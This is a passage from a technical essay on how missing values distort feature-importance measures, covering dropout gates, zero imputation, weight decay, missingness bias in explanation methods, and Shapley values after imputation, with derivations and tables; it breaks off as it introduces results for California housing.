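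The results only partly match the theory. In the attention model, x₄ alone moved the point 5.15 units from its position for an empty record, and the two coordinates together moved it 5.10, as expected if x₄ and the pair each determine the class. But noise alone moved it 3.44, nearly as far as the first coordinate alone (3.69). Penny-Dimri and colleagues describe the noise variable as very close to the point of maximal uncertainty. That description fits the ensemble, where noise moved the point only 0.04 and x₄ moved it 4.37, but not the attention model, where part of the distance from an empty record seems to reflect the presence of any value at all. The measure works much better once one coordinate is present. Noise then adds about 0.4, and x₄ adds 3.18 or 4.16, depending on the coordinate. With both coordinates present, noise adds 0.21 and x₄ adds 1.09.

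The team then measured how far x₄ moved the point as they deleted its values. The table compares two of their four series with a benchmark, the distance with complete data multiplied by x₄'s completeness.

| Share of x₄ missing | Added to an empty record | 9.13 × q | Added to both coordinates | 2.07 × q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.13 | 9.13 | 2.07 | 2.07 |
| 20% | 6.88 | 7.30 | 0.79 | 1.66 |
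| 40% | 5.42 | 5.48 | 0.57 | 1.24 |
| 60% | 3.45 | 3.65 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 1.77 | 1.83 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

When the analyst adds x₄ to an empty record, the distances stay close to the benchmark throughout. Averaging alone could explain this resemblance to the completeness rule, which concerns losses rather than distances. A record with no value for x₄ doesn't move when the analyst "adds" x₄. If the team averaged over all records, those zeros would shrink the average in proportion to q, even if the network always treated x₄ the same way. At 99% missing, an average of 0.09 would mean that the one record in a hundred with a value moved about 9 units, as far as with complete data. On that reading, the network still used x₄ fully whenever it was recorded, even though the gate rated x₄ as noise.

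If the team instead measured only records that contain x₄, the network must have learned to ignore the variable. That seems less likely, because a learned effect would follow q this closely at every step only by coincidence. The distances for x₄ added to a single coordinate follow the same line fairly well. When x₄ is added to the first coordinate, for example, the distance falls from 7.84 to 4.62 at 40% missing and 0.07 at 99%.

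Averaging can't explain the drop in distance when both coordinates are present. With a fifth of the values missing, the distance falls from 2.07 to 0.79, which is less than half the benchmark value. Dividing by q to estimate the movement in records that contain x₄ gives 2.07 with complete data, 0.99 at 20% missing, 0.95 at 40%, and about 0.6 at 60% and 80%. The distance of 0.01 at 99% missing has too few digits for a useful estimate. Most of the drop in estimated movement has therefore occurred by 20% missing.

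The variable x₄ may have lost importance partly because the gaps in it made the network learn the spirals better. A threshold on x₄ is easier to learn than the winding boundary between two spirals. When x₄ is always recorded, the network needs the spirals only when the gate removes x₄. It may therefore learn them poorly, so that x₄ still improves predictions when both spiral coordinates are present. Once a fifth of the points lack x₄, the network has to learn the spirals for those points as well, and x₄ would then add less even to the records that have it. The formulas for the two-variable example leave out this effect because they assume a predictor that is optimal from the start.

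Raw distances are not directly comparable between networks, because a network can stretch its latent space without changing its predictions. With complete data, the distance from an empty record to x₄ was 5.15 in the first set of measurements and 9.13 in the second, and the other distances grew by similar factors. Comparing distances within the same condition removes most of this problem, and the extra drop remains. The movement with both coordinates present is 23% of the movement from an empty record when x₄ is complete, 11% when 20% of its values are missing, and 7% when 60% or 80% are missing.

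### An entropy reward or an idle gate

A dropout probability near 0.5 could mean that training pushed the gate there, or that the gate began near 0.5 and never moved. In the first case, an entropy reward pulls p towards 0.5, and the remaining values of x₄ are too few to counteract it. In the second, a variable missing from 99% of records rarely affects the loss, so its gate receives almost no gradient. Dropout Feature Ranking starts every gate at 0.5, and a network that did the same would leave its sparsest variables there even without an entropy reward.

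The team describe 0.5 as the point of maximum entropy, which suggests the first explanation. Gal and colleagues call the entropy term crucial whenever a network learns its dropout probability. But the strength of the reward matters, and the probabilities for the coordinate give a rough estimate of it.

Take the case where 99% of x₄ is missing. Almost every prediction then depends on the two coordinates. For two equally common classes, a network with no information has a log loss of 0.69, and one that has learned the spirals has a loss near zero. Closing the gate on one coordinate costs about 0.69 when the other is present, which happens about 67% of the time, so the average cost D is roughly 0.46. The coordinate's dropout probability was 0.33. Putting both numbers into the gate formula gives

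$$L = \frac{D}{\log\frac{1-p}{p}} \approx \frac{0.46}{0.71} \approx 0.65$$

That reward is almost as large as the whole prediction loss of a network that guesses. In the objective of Gal and colleagues, a gate on a single unit with 1,000 records has L = 0.001. Their reward grows with the number of units behind the gate, and they point out that large models push p towards 0.5 much harder than small ones. For L to reach 0.65, the gate would need 650 units with 1,000 records, or 130 units with 200 records, so a strong enough reward is possible for a small toy dataset.

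The coordinate's other readings are harder to reconcile with this explanation. When x₄ is complete, the network relies mostly on it and needs the coordinate only when the gate has removed x₄. With L still at 0.65, solving the formula for all the gates together gives the coordinate a dropout probability of about 0.45. This should fall to 0.33 as x₄ is deleted and the network comes to depend on the coordinates. In the experiment, the probability started at 0.32 and barely changed, even though the coordinate became far more necessary.

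Training that ended before the gates had settled would explain this better. Optimisers such as Adam, which the team considered in later benchmark tests, rescale each step, so a gate with a steady slope moves at about the same speed whether the slope is steep or shallow. Suppose every gate started at 0.5 and training always ran for a similar number of steps. The coordinate's gate would move about the same distance each time and finish near 0.32, however useful the coordinate was. The gate on the noise variable would have no consistent direction and would stay near 0.5, as would the gate on x₄ once its values became rare enough.

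This is a guess from a few numbers. It assumes a starting value of 0.5 and a network that had learned to use both x₄ and the spirals well. If the network used x₄ badly even when x₄ had no missing values, it would have needed the coordinate all along, and the coordinate's steady dropout probability would be unsurprising.

The cleanest test would be to repeat the run at 99% missing with the gates starting at 0.1 and at 0.9. Given enough steps, an entropy reward should bring the gates on x₄ and on the noise variable to about 0.5 from both starting points, while idle gates would stay near where they began. A second run could remove only the entropy term, again starting the gates away from 0.5. If a gate still ended at 0.5, the reward couldn't be the cause.

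It would also help to enlarge the dataset a hundredfold at 99% missing, restoring the original number of x₄ values. If the reward is scaled by 1/N and training runs to the end, the dropout probability of x₄ should fall back to roughly its level with complete data, apart from the extra competition from the coordinates. If the number of steps and batch size are unchanged, an idle gate would stay idle, because each batch would still contain x₄ for only one record in a hundred.

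For an analyst who reads importance from such a gate, the fix depends on the cause. If the gate is idle, the analyst can train it for longer or give it more records that contain the variable, and may get a usable ranking from the same data. If a strong reward is holding the gate at 0.5, longer training changes nothing, and the analyst has to weaken the reward or collect more values. In both cases, the analyst can check whether the network trained with 99% of x₄ missing has learned the threshold by testing it on points that contain only x₄. Accurate predictions would show that it has, whatever its gate's value.

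### From the spirals to surgical patients

The team's larger tests measured accuracy, not importance. The attention model was more accurate than LightGBM, a widely used decision-tree program, on 13 of 18 complete datasets. The team then deleted 40% of the values in 40% of the columns, or about 16% of each table. The deletions were completely random in one version, depended on a neighbouring column in another, and depended on the deleted value itself in a third. Overall, in the first and third versions, the attention model without imputation (filling in missing values) did at least as well as models trained on imputed data. Among the exceptions was a gene-sequence dataset called splice, where deletions that depended on the value cut the attention model's accuracy by 40 percentage points, compared with 10 when the team filled the gaps with simple substitutes.

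A network can be accurate even when its importance ranking is misleading. It may give little importance to a sparse column without losing accuracy, because other columns contain the same information, as the coordinates did for x₄. These datasets would have been good for testing whether the gates on the damaged columns rose towards 0.5, since each table mixed columns that were 60% complete with fully complete ones.

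The ranking matters more when doctors see it. Penny-Dimri, Bergmeir and colleagues (2023), in *Paying attention to cardiac surgical risk*, trained a related attention network on 153,932 heart operations in an Australian and New Zealand registry. It predicted complications and death from up to 41 variables, without needing missing values to be filled in. They tested it on 7,343 operations at a Boston hospital that recorded only 14 of those variables. For death within 30 days it scored 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An ensemble of decision trees that also worked with the gaps unfilled scored the same, but when they filled the gaps with simple substitutes, the tree ensemble scored only 0.57.

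For each patient, the network also produces a heat map of the attention weight it gave each variable. The researchers offer these maps as explanations of individual predictions, and argue that doctors need them to trust the model. Unlike the spiral network's gates, attention weights can differ from patient to patient, so a variable that most patients lack can still receive a high weight for someone who has it. But the network has to learn those weights from the patients whose records contain the variable, and if there are few of them, it may never learn to use the variable well. A low weight could then mean that a measurement doesn't matter for this patient, or that few records in the training data contain it.

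The published heat maps avoid most of this difficulty because the researchers drew them from a reduced dataset that excluded patients with missing values and kept only the variables available in both countries. This left 149,988 of the 153,932 operations. The maps therefore show how the network uses its inputs on nearly complete records. They don't show how it treats patients with many gaps or variables that the training hospitals seldom recorded, although the ability to work with such data is one of the model's main attractions. It would be easy to repeat the spiral test on the registry by deleting a well-recorded predictor such as age for most of the training patients, then measuring how much attention it gets in patients whose age was kept.

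### TabNet and the missing swimming pools

TabNet, another neural network for tables, has its own kind of gate. It processes each record in several steps, and at each step a learned mask selects which variables to use. This mask is different from the indicator that marks which values are missing. Adding up the selections over many records gives each variable an importance score.

Regouby (2026), in *Training a Tabnet model from missing-values dataset*, compared these scores on records of house sales in Ames, Iowa, with and without missing values. In the original table, a house without a pool has a pool area of zero, and a house without a basement has a basement area of zero. Regouby replaced such zeros, and some matching labels such as "no garage", with missing values. This left 13% of the table missing, and a few variables more than 90% missing. TabNet can mask those entries.

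In the spiral experiment, Penny-Dimri's team destroyed information about x₄, whereas Regouby used the same houses in both versions and mostly recoded information that was already there. The gaps in the housing data were also informative, because a missing garage area means the house has no garage, which should affect the price. Regouby left some related variables, such as pool condition, unchanged so that the network could still work out which houses had no pool.

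In pretraining, each network learned to reconstruct hidden parts of the table without seeing prices. On the original table, the ten highest-scoring variables included three basement variables that have a few gaps in the recoded version. On the recoded table, no variable with a large share of gaps was in the top ten. Regouby then trained both networks to predict sale prices. With zeros, the top ten included the area of a second type of basement finish, which is zero for 88% of houses, and the garage finish, which is absent for 5%. With explicit gaps, the only incomplete variable in the top ten was garage area, which is missing for 5% of houses.

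Regouby takes the absence of sparse variables after pretraining as evidence that the network has captured the interactions between variables properly. The spiral experiment suggests another possible explanation. If the masks can't select a missing value, a variable with 88% of its values missing can get importance from only 12% of the houses. Its total would then be about an eighth of what a complete variable would get from the same weight per house. That alone could push it out of the top ten, whatever the network had learned about basements.

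The zeros in the original table also carry information, so they aren't a neutral baseline. A zero in the basement column means there is no finished area, and the mask can select it like any other number. The column's score therefore reflects the value of knowing both whether there is a finished area and how large it is. Replacing the zeros with gaps removes the information about whether there is one from the column. The network then has to get it from other variables, whose scores may rise as a result.

 

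These results come from one run of each network, and Regouby warns that the rankings vary a lot from run to run. The pretrained networks also did badly on houses they hadn't seen. By the end of pretraining, the loss on the training houses was about 7 for the original table and 11 for the recoded one, while the loss on held-out houses was about 1 million and 21 million. Regouby ends with the intuition that explicit gaps will give better results than zeros, but doesn't compare how accurately the two networks predict prices. Thirty runs of each version, as in the spiral experiment, would show whether the sparse basement variable consistently leaves the top ten or did so by chance. Deleting values at random from a complete variable, such as the year of construction, would separate the effect of the gaps from the effect of what they mean.

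## Zeros in place of missing values: how gaps change a network's weights

The spiral network skips missing values, but modellers who use other networks often replace them with zeros, as Chang and colleagues did with their intensive-care data. These zeros affect training even in a column standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, where zero is the average. They can reduce a variable's influence on the network before anyone computes an importance score.

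### Why a zero leaves the weights unchanged

During training, each weight moves in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. For the weight that connects input x_j to unit k in the first layer, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{kj}} = \delta_k\, x_j$$

where δ_k is the error signal that comes back from the later layers. If x_j is zero, so is the gradient, however wrong the prediction was. Training then reduces the error through the biases and through the weights of variables that do have values. A variable with 10% completeness trains its first-layer weights on a tenth of the records, while a complete variable trains on all of them.

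Suppose two standardised inputs each have a true slope of 1 and a starting weight of zero, and training uses plain gradient descent. When the weight of an input with no missing values reaches 0.95, the weight of an input recorded in only one case in ten has reached 0.26. Both weights would eventually reach 1, but many modellers stop training early to avoid overfitting. Optimisers such as Adam narrow this difference but do not necessarily close it.

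### What weight decay adds

Longer training doesn't help if the modeller also uses weight decay, or a ridge penalty, which adds λw² to the loss and so pulls every weight towards zero. The pull applies at every step, but only records with a value pull the weight back up. For the single input above, the expected loss (without the noise) is

$$q(1-w)^2 + m + \lambda w^2$$

and the slope that minimises it is w = q/(q + λ). The variable's average contribution to the prediction, meaning the average size of w·x over all records, is proportional to qw. The table uses λ = 0.1.

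| Completeness q | Fitted slope w | Average contribution qw | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

When completeness falls tenfold, the contribution falls eighteenfold, from 0.91 to 0.05, and the reduction in error falls thirteenfold. Under the completeness rule, both would have fallen tenfold. The extra loss accurately describes this network, which responds to a recorded value at only half the correct strength. But it comes from a training setting, not from how informative the variable is or how often it is recorded.

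Adding records at the same completeness wouldn't change these slopes, because the formula contains q but not the number of records. In the gate of Gal and colleagues, by contrast, the entropy reward weakens as the dataset grows. If the modeller applied the penalty only to records that have a value, the slope would be 0.91 at every completeness.

### Correlated variables take over

Zeros can shift weight between variables even without weight decay. In *Naive imputation implicitly regularizes high-dimensional linear models*, Ayme, Boyer and colleagues (2023) prove that when values are missing completely at random, a linear model trained on zero-filled data behaves like one trained on complete data with a ridge penalty. If all variables are standardised and equally complete, and their gaps are independent, the strength of this penalty is m/q, where m is the share of values missing and q is the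 share recorded. It is 1 when half the values are missing and 9 when 90% are.

The penalty applies to a variable's weight times its completeness. A variable on its own loses no more weight than the completeness rule predicts, but when variables overlap, the weight is also spread across them. Ayme and colleagues give the extreme case of d identical inputs, each equal to the outcome and each half missing. A weight of 1 on one input leaves a squared error of 0.5, while a weight of 2/d on every input leaves 1/d. With ten copies, the error is 0.1 and each input has a weight of only 0.2, even though any one of them determines the outcome.

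When completeness differs between variables, their general formula implies a separate penalty of m/q for each one, and a complete variable pays nothing. This favours x₁ in the two-variable example, where only x₂, the variable that produces the outcome, has gaps. For a linear model with zeros in the gaps and no mask, the best weights are

$$w_1 = \frac{0.8m}{1-0.64q}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{0.36}{1-0.64q}$$

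| Share of x₂ missing | Weight: x₂ | Weight: x₁ | Contribution: x₂ | Contribution: x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 36% | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| 90% | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.77 |

An analyst who ranks the variables by weight would put x₁ above x₂ once 45% of x₂'s values are missing, and one who ranks them by average contribution would do so at 31%. A ridge penalty of 0.1 lowers these thresholds to 41% and 28%.

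The linear model uses the same weight on x₁ whether or not x₂ is present. At 50% missing, that weight is 0.59, between the optimal weights of 0 when x₂ is present and 0.8 when it is missing. The leave-out importance of x₂ is 0.095, about half the 0.18 that the completeness rule gives for an optimal model. A network with a mask and a hidden layer could learn to switch between the two weights.

Filling gaps with zeros need not reduce accuracy much. Ayme and colleagues show that the resulting error shrinks as the number of overlapping variables grows, and Ayme, Boyer and colleagues (2024), in *Random features models*, argue that the method remains reasonable even with very few variables. A modeller could therefore see good predictions, conclude that the zeros were harmless, and still get a misleading ranking of the inputs from the weights.

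### Outputs that depend on the number of gaps

If columns are not standardised, zeros also shift the prediction. For example, if a unit adds up ten inputs, each with an average of 0.5 and a weight of 0.2, its average output is 1.0 for complete records and 0.5 for records with five gaps, whatever the missing values would have been.

Yi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Why Not to Use Zero Imputation?*, call this the variable sparsity problem. Their simplest theorem covers a network with L layers, no biases and no nonlinear functions, in which every input is recorded with the same probability q:

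$$E[h^L] = q\,\mu_x \prod_{i=1}^{L} n_{i-1}\,\mu_w^{(i)}$$

Here h^L is the output, μ_x is the average input, n_{i−1} is the number of units feeding layer i, and μ_w^{(i)} is the average weight in that layer. The expected output is proportional to completeness. For networks with biases and common nonlinear functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the proof gives only a lower bound that depends on completeness.

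The team then hid random parts of a test record and watched how the prediction changed. For an intensive-care patient, the predicted probability of death rose with the number of test results the network received, although death rates in the data did not. In data on film ratings and on gene activity in single cells, predictions also depended on the number of known entries.

The theorem can't explain the drift in the intensive-care data. The team had standardised those inputs, so μ_x is zero and the formula gives the same expected output at any completeness. Some drift is correct, because a patient with alarming results should look less ill when half of them are hidden and the network has less evidence. But that can't account for a rise in every patient, and Yi and colleagues report that the trend was very consistent across test records.

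Their correction, Sparsity Normalization, multiplies every value in a record by the average number of values per record, then divides it by the number of values in that record. If the average patient has 20 results, a patient with 10 has each one doubled.

The gains in accuracy varied. On the largest of three film-rating datasets, the typical error of one recommendation network fell from 0.886 to 0.846 stars. On Korean health-insurance records of about 300,000 people, the correction beat eleven alternatives, including mean imputation, at predicting each of five diseases. The margins were small. For diabetes, the area under the curve (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.912 to 0.928. On the intensive-care data, the correction made no real difference. The area was 0.815 with it and 0.818 without it.

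The correction rescales each patient's whole record by one number, which doesn't solve the problem in the weight-decay example. A rare blood test is still zero for most patients, so its weights still get few updates. The correction also makes a variable's contribution depend on how many other results the patient has. The same glucose reading counts twice as much for a patient with 10 results as for a patient with 20, and an importance score that adds up contributions will include that difference.

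### Acting on the gradients or the weights

Since the trouble starts with the product of error signal and input, one remedy is to change that product. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Importance Learning for Incomplete Observations*, multiply each input's part of the gradient by a number a_j between 0 and 1, which they call its importance:

$$W \leftarrow W - \alpha\,\delta\,(x \odot a)^\top$$

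where α is the learning rate. A second network chooses a afresh for each record at each training step, using the record, its mask, the first layer's output and the current prediction. It learns by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward, and its reward is a low prediction loss.

The team tested this by predicting septic shock from 2,166 intensive-care records with 72% of values missing. Accuracy was 93.3%, against 92.2% for a standard method that predicts missing values from the other variables. When they replaced the learned numbers with the plain mask, so that gaps gave no update and recorded values gave a full one, accuracy fell to 89.2%. Besides blocking updates for gaps, the learned numbers must therefore have weakened updates for recorded values or let some through for missing ones. Updates for missing values require a placeholder other than zero, because a zero makes the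 product zero whatever a_j is.

This "importance" describes how strongly one entry in one record should change the weights at one moment in training, so it doesn't rank the variables. A very useful variable could get a low value late in training because its weights already fit well. Averaging a_j over the records wouldn't measure what the finished network relies on.

In *Neural Network Feature Selection (NNFS) for Incomplete and High-Dimensional Data*, Bagherpour and Ebrahimi (2025) scale every column to values above 0 and at most 1, enter gaps as zeros, and describe a missing value as an inactive neuron. After training, they rank variables by aggregating the weights attached to each input. This score measures how strongly the network responds to a value when one is recorded, so gaps should lower it less than they lower a score averaged over all records. In the weight-decay example, the weight-based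 score would fall from 0.91 to 0.50 as completeness drops to 10%, while the average contribution falls to 0.05.

At very low completeness, though, the score could depend mostly on the training set-up. Without weight decay, a variable that almost never has a value roughly keeps its random starting weights, and may outrank a complete variable whose weights training has reduced to near zero. With weight decay, the rarely recorded variable falls to the bottom of the ranking. The scaling may also cause problems. It keeps real values distinct from gaps, but it gives every column a positive average, the condition under which the theorem of Yi and colleagues predicts drift.

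Bagherpour and Ebrahimi deleted values at random from four datasets and measured how accurately a random forest could classify records using the selected variables. They report that their method performed well as more values went missing. But this doesn't test whether a variable's score depends on how often its values are missing. If the deletions were spread evenly over the columns, as the description suggests, all the variables lost about the same share of their values. A better test would delete values from only the best variables and see whether they kept their rank.

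### When an explanation method removes a value

Gaps also matter after training because many explanation methods create them. To score an input, these methods replace it with a substitute value and measure how the prediction changes. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) lists zeros and column averages among the established substitute values used to compute Shapley values.

A network trained on complete data has not learned to handle such gaps. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of photographs given to a standard image network, ResNet-50. Its predictions shifted towards classes such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze", which resemble the pattern of black squares. With a quarter of the image gone, the predictions had little to do with what remained. The team then ran LIME, which scores image regions by switching them on and off, using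 eight different colours to fill the switched-off regions. The resulting explanations agreed with one another hardly more than random ones did. Retraining the network on images with half the patches removed greatly reduced the problem.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a correction that takes much less computation. They measure the distortion by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after random removals, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of frequencies match. A shift from an even split between two classes to 74–26 gives a divergence of about 0.12, and a shift to 55–45 gives 0.005.

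Their method, MCal, leaves the model alone and adjusts its output scores z:

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

It chooses W and b so that the adjusted prediction for a record with values removed matches the model's prediction for the intact record. With two classes, W and b contain only six numbers in total. Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate adjustment for each removal rate, which takes seconds per adjustment. The table shows the average distortion on eight medical datasets, using figures from an earlier draft of *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*.

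| Dataset | Uncorrected | Retrained on removals | Model's built-in handling of gaps | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue images | 0.187 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA exam questions | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA exam questions | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet patient records | 0.117 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.0050 |
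| Breast cancer table | 0.102 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| Fetal heart-rate table | 0.106 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

MCal had the lowest distortion on every dataset except the brain scans. The comparison favours it somewhat, because it had a separate adjustment for each removal rate, while retraining produced one model for all rates. With a single adjustment, MCal usually did worse than retraining. The team also checked the explanations on the brain scans. After the correction, the inputs that LIME and SHAP (a Shapley method) ranked highest preserved more of the model's original confidence.

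The last two rows are the most relevant to tables with gaps. They used XGBoost, a decision-tree program that accepts missing values, and using that ability roughly doubled or tripled the distortion. A likely reason is that the training data had few or no gaps, so the model had no basis for handling them.

The measure also counts some correct behaviour as distortion. If two-thirds of patients are healthy and every value is removed, the best guess is "healthy" for everybody, which scores 0.41. MCal's adjustment depends on how many inputs are missing, not on which ones. For a model with a single output score, the adjustment at a given removal rate only stretches and shifts that score, so it would normally leave the ranking unchanged for an analyst who removes one variable at a time.

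It also can't correct for what a zero meant in training. When a network is trained on zero-filled hospital records, zeros are common in its data, but they mean "not recorded". If doctors mostly skip a test for healthier patients, replacing a normal result with a zero can make the patient look healthier still. The normal result would then appear in the explanation as evidence of illness.

In *PROMISSING*, Kia, Mohammadian Rad and colleagues (2022) explain a prediction by marking an input as missing, which the network handles the same way it handled missing values in training. A missing value adds nothing to a first-layer unit and also removes 1/p of the unit's bias, where p is the number of inputs. A record with no values therefore gives every first-layer unit an input of exactly zero.

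They tried this on 376 patients with psychotic disorders, predicting recovery after four weeks of treatment from twelve kinds of data with 13% of values missing. The area under the curve was 0.67, about the same as with imputation (0.66). As they removed one kind of data after another, the predicted probability moved towards 0.5, whereas the network trained on imputed values kept making definite predictions. For one patient, removing the demographic data changed the predicted probability of recovery by about 0.5. This change correctly measures how the network's prediction for this patient would have differed without those data. If the gaps in the training records were informative, it also includes whatever the network learned from the absence itself.

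## California housing: Shapley values after imputation and in boosted trees

Kia and colleagues built a network that recognises when a value is missing. Most analysts instead impute the missing values and then compute Shapley values as if the data had been complete. Vo and colleagues measured how imputation affects those Shapley values. Their main dataset comes from the 1990 US census and covers 20,640 districts in California. The task is to predict a district's median house price from variables such as median income, latitude and longitude. They also used a diabetes dataset, the MNIST images of handwritten digits, and a dataset of 214 glass samples.

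They deleted between 20% and 80% of the values completely at random, filled the gaps, trained a model and averaged the absolute Shapley values over the test records. They ran each experiment ten times. The simplest of their six imputation methods fills each gap with the column's average. MICE predicts each variable from the others by regression, in repeated rounds, and missForest does the same with random forests. DIMV uses the formula for normally distributed variables that gave 0.8x₁ in the two-variable example. SOFT-IMPUTE looks for a few simple patterns that reproduce the whole table, and GAIN trains two neural networks against each other. They also gave the incomplete table directly to XGBoost, which needs no imputation. They compared all the results with those from a model trained on the complete data.

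They found that the choice of imputation method changes the Shapley values. In the 2026 journal version, Vo and colleagues add that XGBoost can give substantially worse explanations when it handles missing values itself than when the analyst imputes them first.

### What a mean-filled value contributes

Vo and colleagues prove one result, for a linear model with a single input. The Shapley value of that input for record j is the distance between the model's prediction for the record and its average prediction:

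$$\phi_j = (\beta_0 + \beta z_j) - (\beta_0 + \beta\bar{x}) = \beta\,(z_j - \bar{x})$$

Here β is the slope, z_j is the record's value and x̄ is the average of the training column. If z_j is missing, the analyst fills it with x̄, and the difference is zero. Filling the training column in the same way doesn't move its average, because extra copies of an average leave it where it was. Only records with a real value therefore count towards the score:

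$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}|\phi_j| = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\ \text{observed}} |\beta|\,|z_j - \bar{x}|$$

When values are missing completely at random, this average equals the score on complete test records multiplied by completeness, so a variable recorded in one test record out of ten has a tenth of its complete-record score. The completeness rule gives the same factor for leave-out importance but requires an optimal model, while this result follows from just a linear model and an average.

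The proof extends to linear models with several inputs if the Shapley values ignore correlations, since each input's Shapley value is then its slope times its distance from its average. It doesn't extend to nonlinear models. Suppose a model trained on complete data predicts x² for an input x with mean 0 and variance 1. Its average prediction is 1, but its prediction at the average input is 0, so x gets a Shapley value of −1 in any record where it was filled in with the mean.

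### Gaps in the training data

Vo and colleagues also argue that while gaps in the test data lower a variable's score, gaps in the training data can raise it. The slope of a one-variable regression is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. Mean imputation puts extra values at the centre of the column, which reduces the variance, and a smaller denominator could mean a steeper slope. They calculate that deleting the value in record i changes the covariance by

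$$-\frac{1}{N}(y_i - \bar{y})(x_i - \bar{x}')$$

where x̄′ is the average of the remaining values. This is positive for some records and negative for others.

But if values are missing completely at random, the covariance shrinks on average by the same proportion as the variance. Writing out the slope after mean imputation makes this plain:

$$\beta' = \frac{\sum_{\text{observed}} (x_i - \bar{x}')(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sum_{\text{observed}} (x_i - \bar{x}')^2}$$

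Every filled record adds zero to both sums, so β′ equals the slope fitted to the complete records alone. The missing values make β′ less precise but don't change it on average, so a rise in one sample is sampling error.

In a dataset the size of California's, that error is tiny. With 20,000 records, a true slope of 1 and noise as large as the signal, the standard error is 0.007 with complete data and 0.016 when 80% of the values are missing. The claim does hold for a useless variable. Its true slope is zero, but its estimated slope is almost never exactly zero, and because the score averages absolute values, an error in either direction adds to the variable's importance. If 80% of the training values are missing and the test records are complete, a useless variable's expected score is 2.2 times what it would be with complete training data. In a small dataset, that increase might rank it above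 a variable with a weak but real effect.

*ITU-DESC* filled gaps with random draws from the column. This preserves the variance but reduces the covariance with the target, so the slope falls to qβ. That slope applies to every record, including those with imputed values, and the average absolute score is again q times the original. However, random draws reduce predictive accuracy more than mean imputation does. With half the values missing, a variable that could have explained all the predictable variation explains half of it after mean imputation and a quarter after random draws.

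### Two variables with gaps in both

With a second variable, gaps can change the slopes systematically. In the two-variable example, both variables average zero, so mean imputation without a mask is the zero-filling case from the previous section. There, gaps in the training data for x₂ alone raised the slope of x₁ and therefore its importance score. The average contribution of x₁ overtook that of x₂ at 31% missing, and more records wouldn't reverse this.

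Vo and colleagues deleted values from the whole table, not from one chosen variable, so a closer comparison gives x₁ and x₂ the same completeness q, with independent gaps. Both values are then present in only q² of the records. The covariance between the two columns shrinks by q², while each column's variance and its covariance with the outcome shrink by q. The least-squares slopes solve

$$w_1 + 0.8q\,w_2 = 0.8, \qquad 0.8q\,w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

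| Share missing in both | Slope: x₂ | Slope: x₁ | Average contribution: x₂ | Average contribution: x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Now x₂ stays ahead at every missing rate, so an experiment that deletes values evenly, as this one did, is unlikely to show a strong variable falling below its substitute because of its own missing values. But the lead narrows, and with 80% of values missing, x₂ contributes only 1.4 times as much as a variable with no effect on the outcome.

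### Why median income lost so little

Latitude, longitude and median income were the top three variables in the California data under every method. Latitude ranked first with complete data, but median income ranked first under every method when 20% of the values were missing. As the share of missing values rose from 20% to 80%, the score of median income fell from about 0.15 to 0.13 under the six imputation methods but rose from 0.33 to 0.69 in XGBoost without imputation.

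The score fell from 0.15 to 0.13, much less than the theorem predicts. Completeness dropped from 80% to 20%, so under mean imputation the score should have fallen to about 0.04. To keep it at 0.13, the slope would have had to grow about three and a half times. The slope of a stand-in such as x₁ does grow as more values go missing, and its contribution in the table falls by only two-fifths over the same range. But median income is a strong predictor of house prices in its own right, so this effect can't explain much of the difference.

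The prediction errors suggest that less than 80% of the California data labelled 80% missing was actually missing among the values that mattered for prediction. With mean imputation, the mean squared error on California test prices was 0.254 at 20% missing and 0.243 at 80%, although the increase should have removed three-quarters of the remaining values. On the diabetes data, the same error rose from 0.188 to 0.535.

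Vo and colleagues list nine variables for California. If each were missing 80% of the time, independently, about 13% of districts, or nearly 2,800, would have no values at all. (They left out the 80% run on the glass data, which also has nine variables, because some samples had no values left.) The best guess for an empty district is the average price, and the error of that guess is the variance of prices. If the prices were standardised, the empty districts alone would add 0.13 to the test error. To reach the total of 0.243, the other districts would then need an average error of 0.13, which is lower than the best method's 0.174 at 20% missing, even though most of them would have only one or two known values. In the dataset's usual unit of $100,000, prices have a variance of about 1.3, which makes the figures even harder to reconcile.

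Perhaps the deletion step removed less than intended, or the test records had fewer gaps than the training records. According to the description of the team's code, SimulaMet's *SHAP*, both sets of records should have gaps, but the published notebooks cover only the 20% runs, so they can't show whether either problem occurred in the 80% run. Until someone repeats that run and counts the gaps, the small fall in California is poor evidence that imputation preserves a variable's importance.

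### Accurate predictions with inaccurate scores

Vo and colleagues also compared each method's prediction error with its Shapley error, the mean squared difference between its Shapley values and those of the reference model. These are the results for California:

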